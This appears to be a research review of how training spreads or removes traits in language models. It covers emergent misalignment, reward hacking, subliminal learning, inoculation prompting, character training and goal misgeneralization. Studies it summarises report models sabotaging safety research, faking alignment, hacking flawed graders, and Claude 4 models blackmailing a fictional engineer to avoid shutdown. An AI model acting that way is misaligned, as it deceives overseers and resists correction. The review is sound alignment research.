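In the examples so far, the same habit moved between contexts. In emergent misalignment, training on one behaviour also changes quite different ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

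Reinforcement learning had this effect too. The OpenAI team trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one narrow field, and the model became more broadly misaligned as training went on. A score carries much less information than a full example answer, so the model could hardly have learned a malicious character from the scores alone. The team concluded that it probably already had a representation of one. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

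To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then tested the effect of strengthening each one. This left ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful one represented a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

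In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, including some related to sarcasm and manipulation. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text linked to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that if a model becomes more likely to write insecure code because a villain-like feature has grown stronger, it also becomes more likely to do other things that villains do in stories, even if training doesn't reward them.

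Milder traits can spread as well. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its partner and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as a game in which one player decides how to split some money.

All of these rewards directly favoured bad or selfish answers. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the check instead of doing the task, is a more ordinary way for training to go wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version of the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The prompts included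 hints about possible hacks. In runs where the model learned to hack, misalignment on other tests rose at about the same time, but it did not rise in the other runs.

The breadth of the effect varies. In the OpenAI team's own test, reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The change can also be easy to reverse, as when 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, the villain features come from pretraining, so the examples may have weakened them without removing them.

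### A reward with no character attached

Bad code already has unpleasant associations in pretraining text, which may be why rewarding it brings out an unpleasant character. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (ICML 2026) studied the effect of rewards without such associations. The experimenters trained language models to move through a maze made of emotionally neutral emoji. Stepping on one kind earned a reward, and stepping on another brought a penalty.

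They then extracted one vector from the models' activations on rewarded moves and another from those on punished moves, and added each to the models' activations during unrelated tasks. The punishment vector made the models report negative states, refuse requests, express uncertainty and keep backtracking. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The results were similar when they swapped which emoji earned rewards and which earned penalties.

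The vectors also worked on models that had never seen the maze, so the training had used a direction that already existed. The paper calls it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model's goals. The paper does not claim that the models feel anything. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction in Qwen3-8B by putting synthetic records of trial and error in its prompt. Activations along this direction differed between correct and corrupted code, and pushing them towards the "going well" end made the model correct itself less.

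If ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same direction, a reward for correct mathematics could change how confident a model sounds or how readily it refuses requests, even though the reward depends on neither. But the evidence comes mainly from adding vectors by hand, so it shows what moving a model in this direction can do, but not how far a normal training run moves it. The direction also seems too general to explain why a model favors one particular word.

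### Traits carried by seemingly unrelated data

When a later model trains on an earlier one's answers, it can pick up habits that are visible in the text, such as mentioning goblins. It can sometimes also pick up traits that nobody can see in the text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

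Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation based on the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified version supposes that the teacher has the original weights plus a small change Δ, while the student has the original weights. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

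η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ, the teacher's direction, is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative because ‖JΔ‖² is a squared length. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it if the two outputs already match. The student may still not acquire the love of cats, because the part of Δ that it picks up may have little to do with cats.

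Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly trained small adapters rather than all the weights, and the result depended on the adapters' size. At the best size, training a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9 to 50 per cent. When they tested the student without the system prompt used in training, the share was only 13 per cent. Training all the weights eliminated the effect.

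In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a teacher's preference did transfer to its student when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. Unlike Cloud and colleagues, they also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, 19 per cent did, and the typical gain was under one point.

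Some of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but at most 36 per cent in another family of models.

They also tested on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use. The student writes the text, and the training target is the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed to the student more consistently this way and with less training, even though the student's text contained no mention of the animal.

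OpenAI's fix filters out training examples that mention goblins, but the remaining answers still come from a model that tends to mention them, and training on those answers might pass on some of that tendency. OpenAI reported no test of this. The effect may be small, since it disappears easily in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

### Do habits grow over generations?

If each model learns from the previous one's answers, a slight habit could in principle grow stronger with every generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits: superstitious optimism, a blissful mystical tone, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They gave a model one of the traits, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, then another fresh copy on that copy's answers, and so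 on. Another model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait.

With SFT, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough examples per generation, the blissful tone lasted at least 20 generations without getting stronger. Traits grew in a few settings, but small changes could reverse this. The superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and died out when it had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues also tested three of the traits with free-form documents instead of chat answers, and saw growth in only 12 of 270 trials. When traits did grow under either method, the writing usually deteriorated badly, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emoji.

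Imitation alone should not strengthen a trait. If 20 per cent of the examples show it, a model that imitates them perfectly will show it 20 per cent of the time. Imperfect imitation and small samples can change the rate, but they don't consistently raise it.

Preference training can provide such a push. Roe and colleagues used DPO on pairs of answers, always preferring the latest model's answer to the original model's. Superstitious optimism and the blissful tone kept growing, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one's weights. The traits mostly did not grow when each generation restarted from the original weights, except in a setting with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the growth stopped after the second generation.

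A simplified calculation shows where the difference could come from. The ideal result of DPO multiplies the trait's odds in the model it starts from by

(odds in preferred answers / odds in rejected answers)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly DPO holds the model near that starting point. Suppose β = 1, the original model shows the trait in 5 per cent of answers, and the first trained version shows it in 20 per cent. The odds in the preferred answers are then 4.75 times those in the rejected ones. If training continues from the 20 per cent model, the trait rises to about 54 per cent. In the next generation, the gap between preferred and rejected answers is larger, and the trait rises to about 96 per cent. If training restarts from the 5 per cent model each time, the trait stays at 20 per cent.

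With a smaller β, the ideal restarted model would also show growth. Roe and colleagues' runs with smaller values mostly showed none, presumably because real training stops well before reaching that ideal. But the calculation shows how repeated comparison with an old model can strengthen whatever has changed since that model.

These results make it less likely that recycled SFT data alone could have made goblin mentions more common. The data could have passed the habit from one model to the next, while the Nerdy reward made it more frequent. But Roe and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they used the models' answers without selecting the best. If OpenAI chose high-scoring answers for reuse, and the Nerdy reward had raised the scores of answers that mentioned goblins, the selection could have strengthened the habit further.

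### Asking for the trait during training

One way to limit the spread is to ask for the unwanted trait during training and stop asking afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the start of every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

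Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model less. In SFT, the push on a token's logit is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals remain as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

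The method also works on broader traits. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of training data that causes emergent misalignment, such as insecure code. The trained models still learned the narrow habit but became much less malicious in general. A prompt about coding that mentioned no flaw gave no protection. Even with the malicious prompt in training, telling the trained model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the broader misalignment.

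In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation prompts with preventative steering, which adds a trait's persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on strongly "evil" answers. The model then scored 92 out of 100 for evil without a defence, 32 with inoculation and 33 with steering. At the same strengths, both defences also cut how much the model learned of a harmless habit, writing in capitals, by about half when it trained on the same kind of data.

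Although the scores were similar, the two methods affected training differently. Grant and colleagues measured whether each training example pushed the model's activations towards the evil vector or away from it. Without a defence, the examples pushed activations towards the vector. Inoculation prompts reduced this push nearly to zero, while steering reversed it. Adding the vector makes the activations more evil than the data require, so the model learns to compensate, and this correction remains after the vector is removed.

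The reversal could explain why steering was much better than inoculation at reducing a trait the model already had. When a model that was already strongly evil was trained further on evil data, steering left its evil score 61 points lower than the same training without a defence. Inoculation lowered the score by less than one point. Inoculation prompts work better if every example has the same one, but even then they reduced existing traits only modestly. So inoculation mainly prevents a model from learning a trait, and a developer who discovers the goblins after training would need another method.

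The push along this one direction is only part of the mechanism. When Grant and colleagues removed the direction from the gradient, steering became less effective, but inoculation worked as well as before. Some of the remaining evil also disappeared under a system prompt the model had not seen in training, so part of the trait had become tied to the training context.

In reinforcement learning, the evidence on inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny told their model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It learned to hack but became no more misaligned than models that had never hacked. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit. Both studies measured broader misalignment, while *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking itself. Two Qwen models hacked nearly all the time with a prompt that hinted at the loophole and almost never without it.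 A prompt that described and permitted a loophole worked less well for Zhao and colleagues, whose model still hacked 23 to 45 per cent of the time under other prompts.

Changing a model's stated beliefs beforehand was no substitute. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

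Zhao and colleagues' own method applies a KL penalty only to answers without a system prompt, to hold the default persona near its starting point while the model trains under a different prompt. In their SFT experiment with Qwen, the penalty cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56 to 61 per cent.

They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader. Without the penalty, the model hacked 42 to 55 per cent of the time, even under a prompt that forbade hacking. With the penalty, it hacked at most 0.2 per cent of the time under every prompt and solved 44 per cent of the problems, up from 38 per cent before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but that model solved only 41 per cent. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference in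 accuracy between the two penalties is uncertain.

In the coding experiment, hacking disappeared even under the prompt used in training, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the hack at all, so there was little hacking for reinforcement learning to reward. If a developer wanted goblins only in a Nerdy mode, applying the same penalty early in reinforcement learning might therefore keep them out of that mode too.

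## Whether trained character and preferences survive further training

The goblins spread by accident, but a developer who uses character training to make a model kind or funny wants that personality to appear in every kind of conversation and last through later training. A character that withstands prompts designed to break it can still fade when further training changes the weights, so resistance to prompts and persistence through training need separate tests.

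### An open recipe

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open implementation of character training. They gave 11 characters to each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters include humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones.

Each character begins with a "constitution" of about ten handwritten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Given the constitution, a larger model answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts without instructions. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. The small model's prompts don't include the constitution at this stage, so it learns to answer in character by default.

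In the second stage, called introspection, the small model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts teaches it details that the constitution left out. For example, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

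### How deep the character goes

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Maiya and colleagues found that fine-tuned characters resisted instructions to break character better than characters from a system prompt did. A classifier judged which of the 11 characters each answer fitted best. Adding a persona vector to the activations also worked much better than a system prompt for Llama and Gemma, but it worked poorly for Qwen. The fine-tuned models were more reliable with both DPO and introspection than with DPO alone.

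In another test, the original model answered the first question in its usual neutral style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The earlier answer makes the trained model more likely to continue in that style. The table gives the classifier's F1 score. This combines the share of a character's answers the classifier recognized with how often it was right when it named that character, and a perfect score is 1.

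| Model | DPO only | DPO and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly helped, but it also added training. The experiment did not include a model that got the same amount of extra training on other in-character text, so the benefit may not come from self-reflection in particular.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers selects against traits that cause mistakes, so a character's survival depends partly on how it affects ability. The loving character changed scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most about two points, within the margin of error. The harmful character lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 59 to 42 per cent, probably because its constitution calls for misleading advice. A reward for correct answers would therefore select against the harmful character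 much more strongly than against the loving one. However, these were multiple-choice tests with no written answers, so they could not measure any disadvantage of a character that uses more words.

### Weak expression in tool-using settings

In a 2026 reproduction, the same models lost much of their character when they worked as agents. The experiment used 10 of the 11 characters, omitting the harmful one. On ordinary chat prompts, the F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, close to the original results. The models then received a long system prompt with a list of tools, worked through a task step by step, and sent an email at the end. The scores for the text of these emails were 0.29 to 0.55.

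Some of the character remained, since the scores were above the 0.09 or so expected from guessing at random among 11 characters. Models with DPO but no introspection scored 0.18 to 0.26. A follow-up removed the agent instructions and just asked the models to draft the email. Its results suggested that most of the fall in scores came from the tool-using setup and the rest from the email format. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it may have missed characters that come across differently in a work email.

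The weights were identical in both settings, so training had not removed anything. To show that training removed a trait, researchers would have to test two checkpoints on the same prompts and find the trait less often in the later one. This comparison is easy to get wrong when a developer trains a chat model to work as an agent, because the weights and the typical prompts change together. Suppose the coding model jokes in 20 per cent of its chat answers and 2 per cent of its agent tasks. Comparing chats from before training with agent tasks from after it would show a tenfold fall, even if training had no effect on jokes.

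A trait may also escape selection if the model rarely expresses it. GRPO can only favour or discourage jokes directly if some of the sampled answers contain them. At a joke rate of 2 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no jokes, compared with 17 per cent at a joke rate of 20 per cent. If jokes are rare in agent tasks, reinforcement learning on those tasks would do little to favour or discourage them directly, although changes to shared weights could still affect how often the model jokes in chat.

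Reasoning before answering can hide a trait too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports how much Qwen3.5-9B's answers on a test of self-interest shifted after fine-tuning on data with different shares of harmful examples. When three quarters of the data was harmful, the shift was 30 percentage points if the model answered directly, but only about 1 point if it reasoned first. When all the data was harmful, the shifts were 43 and 12 points. Testing only with reasoning on would have missed most of the change from fine-tuning.

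### Side effects on other traits

Training one character can weaken another trait the model already had. *Side Effects of Character Training*, listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares all 11 Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues released. The models responded to moral dilemmas, and a group of models judged which of two responses better fitted a given constitution. The results are on an Elo scale, like chess ratings, where a 400-point gain means a tenfold increase in the underlying score.

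Training on a constitution raised a model's score for that constitution by 156 points on average, or about 2.5-fold. The smallest gain was 15 points, for a constitution about being good and ethical, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, which left little room for improvement.

Training the model on any of the ten other characters lowered its goodness score, even when the character was loving. In checkpoints from that training, the loving model became more loving early in DPO, while its goodness fell. The new training weakened a trait from an earlier stage, although it did not aim to make the model less good. This was preference training and SFT, so it does not show that reinforcement learning on mathematics would have the same effect.

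Worryingly, the model trained for sarcasm gained 140 points on the constitution for the harmful character, more than the 115 points gained by the model trained on that constitution. Prompting the original model with the sarcastic constitution did not have this effect. The scores give more weight to judges whose own responses rate highly. This weighting makes sense for a constitution about kindness, but a model that behaves harmfully may not be a good judge.

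Some characters were also harder to override than others. In a further experiment, models trained to be loving, sarcastic or harmful were each prompted with those three constitutions in turn. Training accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how loving the responses were, but only 43 per cent of the variation in how harmful they were. A loving prompt removed most of the harmful character's behaviour, while a harmful prompt had little effect on the loving character. *Side Effects of Character Training* attributes this difference to Qwen's pretraining or its earlier training to be harmless. If so, a character may last better when it agrees with what a model learned before. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

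### Later training that favours the trait

Dispositions that researchers deliberately train into a model sometimes survive safety training and sometimes disappear during unrelated training. The outcome may depend on whether the later training supports, opposes or is unrelated to the disposition.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where later training supported a model's trained character. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar agent settings the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour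 to the Claude character.

SFT on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests, reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A smaller dataset, in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1 per cent, even though its scenarios were less like the tests. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution more closely, the rate with this dataset was 19 per cent.

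Training on documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. To test whether such improvements last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, then had either general SFT, SFT on harmless behaviour, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

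According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that began more aligned stayed ahead on every evaluation throughout reinforcement learning. But the reward favoured the behaviour that the earlier training had taught, so the experiment does not show whether that behaviour would have survived under a reward that ignored it.

### Dispositions learned from pretraining documents

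Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instilled dispositions much earlier, during pretraining. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the current model's own.

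The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, reduced this to 9 per cent. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Removing most text about AI reduced the two rates less, to 31 and 22 per cent.

All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The good disposition survived this later training, although some of that training also encouraged safe behaviour.

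Training on similar documents about misaligned AIs raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 per cent, but the increase did not survive SFT and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the documents only towards the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment could last. Whether a disposition survives can therefore depend on when the model learned it, as well as on how much data it learned from.

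### Later training on unrelated tasks

Tice and colleagues did not use RLVR. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a planted disposition survives unrelated rewards. They trained one copy of a pretrained model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, on 230,000 of the positive documents and another copy on 230,000 of the negative ones. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

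After RLVR, the three models still differed in the expected order on questions like those in Tice and colleagues' study. The model trained on positive documents was the most aligned, and the one trained on negative documents was the least. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three models were much more aligned overall.

The copies trained on positive and negative documents mostly behaved alike in more realistic tests, which included conversations that tend to provoke deception, impossible coding problems that often lead to cheating, and tasks with opportunities to break rules secretly. On one broad test of concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on negative documents did better than the one trained on positive documents. Across the agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

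RLVR improved the models' scores on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, although the rewards covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Korbak and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning had a larger effect on these tests than the documents did. Unrelated rewards can therefore change a model's character without making it neutral.

RLVR may not have removed the planted disposition from those settings, since the documents may never have influenced behaviour there. The models also reasoned before they answered, which can hide a change in the weights, as it did in the self-interest tests. Comparing the three copies on the same realistic tests before and after RLVR, with reasoning on and off, would help separate these explanations.

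Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from inside the company that had reported the encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Both can be true because results depend on the training method. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on a broader assessment, while their advice dataset and constitution documents helped in situations unlike the training data. A character that appears only in narrow contexts could survive all later training and still seem to disappear once users give the model mostly new kinds of task.

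Researchers have yet to test whether many improvements in model behavior survive further training. In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to find training methods that reduced ten alignment failures in small models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the researchers did not test whether these gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Rewarding a trait in a small share of training

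A developer can keep rewarding a character during the main reinforcement learning run instead of training it once and hoping that it lasts. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, did this with 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They wrote synthetic conversations in which these traits are difficult to maintain, set in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, and gave each conversation its own criteria for a good response.

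These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard data. On new conversations that tested the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406.

The first model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety, honesty and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, while scores on three evaluations were significantly worse. Sixteen of the 53 used real or user-reported conversations. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

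A version that replaced the 5 per cent with health conversations alone improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding problems, while the comparison model scored 0.136. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of the ten evaluations they examined improved significantly. This shows that the rewards caused the gains, rather than the conversations alone.

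Part of the change was that the model became more cautious. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But caution does not explain most of the gains. When neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

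This is encouraging for a developer worried about stripping, because the traits became stronger even though 95 per cent of the training did not target them. But training rewarded them throughout the run, so they don't count as non-task traits in this report's sense. A run that stopped rewarding them halfway and continued with only the standard data would show whether and how quickly they fade.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. A system prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The same prompt lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models by nearly the same amount, so the trait training had not simply made the model ignore prompts.

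Next, they fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
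| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. The two differed in both their standard reinforcement learning and the trait rewards, so either could explain the difference. Fine-tuning the original comparison model on the same bad advice would help settle this. Jagadeesh and colleagues raise the possibility that large amounts of reinforcement learning generally entrench some of a model's behaviour. If that is right, heavy training could make an existing character, good or bad, harder to remove.

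Small character-trained models can also resist this kind of harmful fine-tuning. *Context Awareness* reports a test of the 11 characters that Maiya and colleagues released. In Qwen, all 11 reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers after the harmful fine-tuning, even those unrelated to ethics. The pattern was similar in Llama, except that the sarcastic character made the model much more vulnerable. The test measured misalignment, so it does not show whether a poetic model was still poetic afterwards.

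### Preferences

A preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another. Researchers need to test preferences separately because a model can change its manner without changing its choices. For example, the coding model could stop joking and still choose debugging over data entry every time.

Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model preferred to adopt before and after character training. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever it preferred without naming its choice. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. They calculated an Elo score for each of about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices.

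On this scale, the difference between two scores gives the probability of each choice. If trait A scores D points more than trait B, the model chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 100 points means the model picks the higher-rated trait about 64 per cent of the time, and a gap of 200 points means 76 per cent. A preference can therefore grow stronger even if the order of the traits stays the same.

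Character training changed both the order and the strength of preferences. After training on the loving constitution, the scores of all three models were more spread out, so their preferences had strengthened. Their rankings also became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also began to avoid traits opposed to their new character, although the constitutions described only the desired behaviour. The judge was the same model that had written the in-character answers for DPO, so it may have recognized that style especially easily.

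Other studies measure preferences between outcomes or tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated how much each model seemed to value each outcome. Larger models made more consistent choices. The welfare section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that when the model could choose between tasks or do none, it tended to avoid harmful ones. The study of 20 models' choices between work tasks also found stronger preferences in more capable models.

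None of these measurements follows a single preference through reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Maiya and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, but that training was meant to change their character. The comparisons between different models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing successive generations of one company's models cannot isolate it either, because developers usually change several parts of the training at once.

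A direct test would offer the same pairs of tasks to many checkpoints from one RLVR run, with reasoning on and off and the order of the options shuffled. The pairs should include tasks that do and don't resemble the training problems, because a growing preference for mathematics during mathematics training could simply reflect practice. The test would also need to record many choices, since even with 1,000 at each checkpoint, a fall in a preference from 64 to 60 per cent could easily be noise.

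## Leftover behaviour in game-playing agents and in models' reasoning text

Researchers have tracked preferences through further training more directly in small game-playing agents. Training these agents well past competent play takes little compute. Many also learn from reward alone, which makes it easier to tell where a habit came from.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco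 and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Running right was useful during training because an agent had to do it to reach the coin. But "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward gave neither an advantage, however long training lasted. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin on 59 per cent of test levels, while a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it on 56 per cent.

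When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it on 56 per cent of such levels, it loses less than 1 per cent of the total reward (0.02 × 0.44). So a very small difference in reward can determine which habit an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to prevent it. These experiments varied the levels throughout training, so they don't show whether a few unusual levels at the end would remove an established habit.

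A small disadvantage does not always have this effect. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Heading for the corner no longer led straight to the cheese, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

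Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time. The agent did not train in the test mazes, so the reward could not correct this habit.

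### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents keep a goal after further training on a different one. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They first trained 12 agents on one object each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents on one of eight objects for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents.

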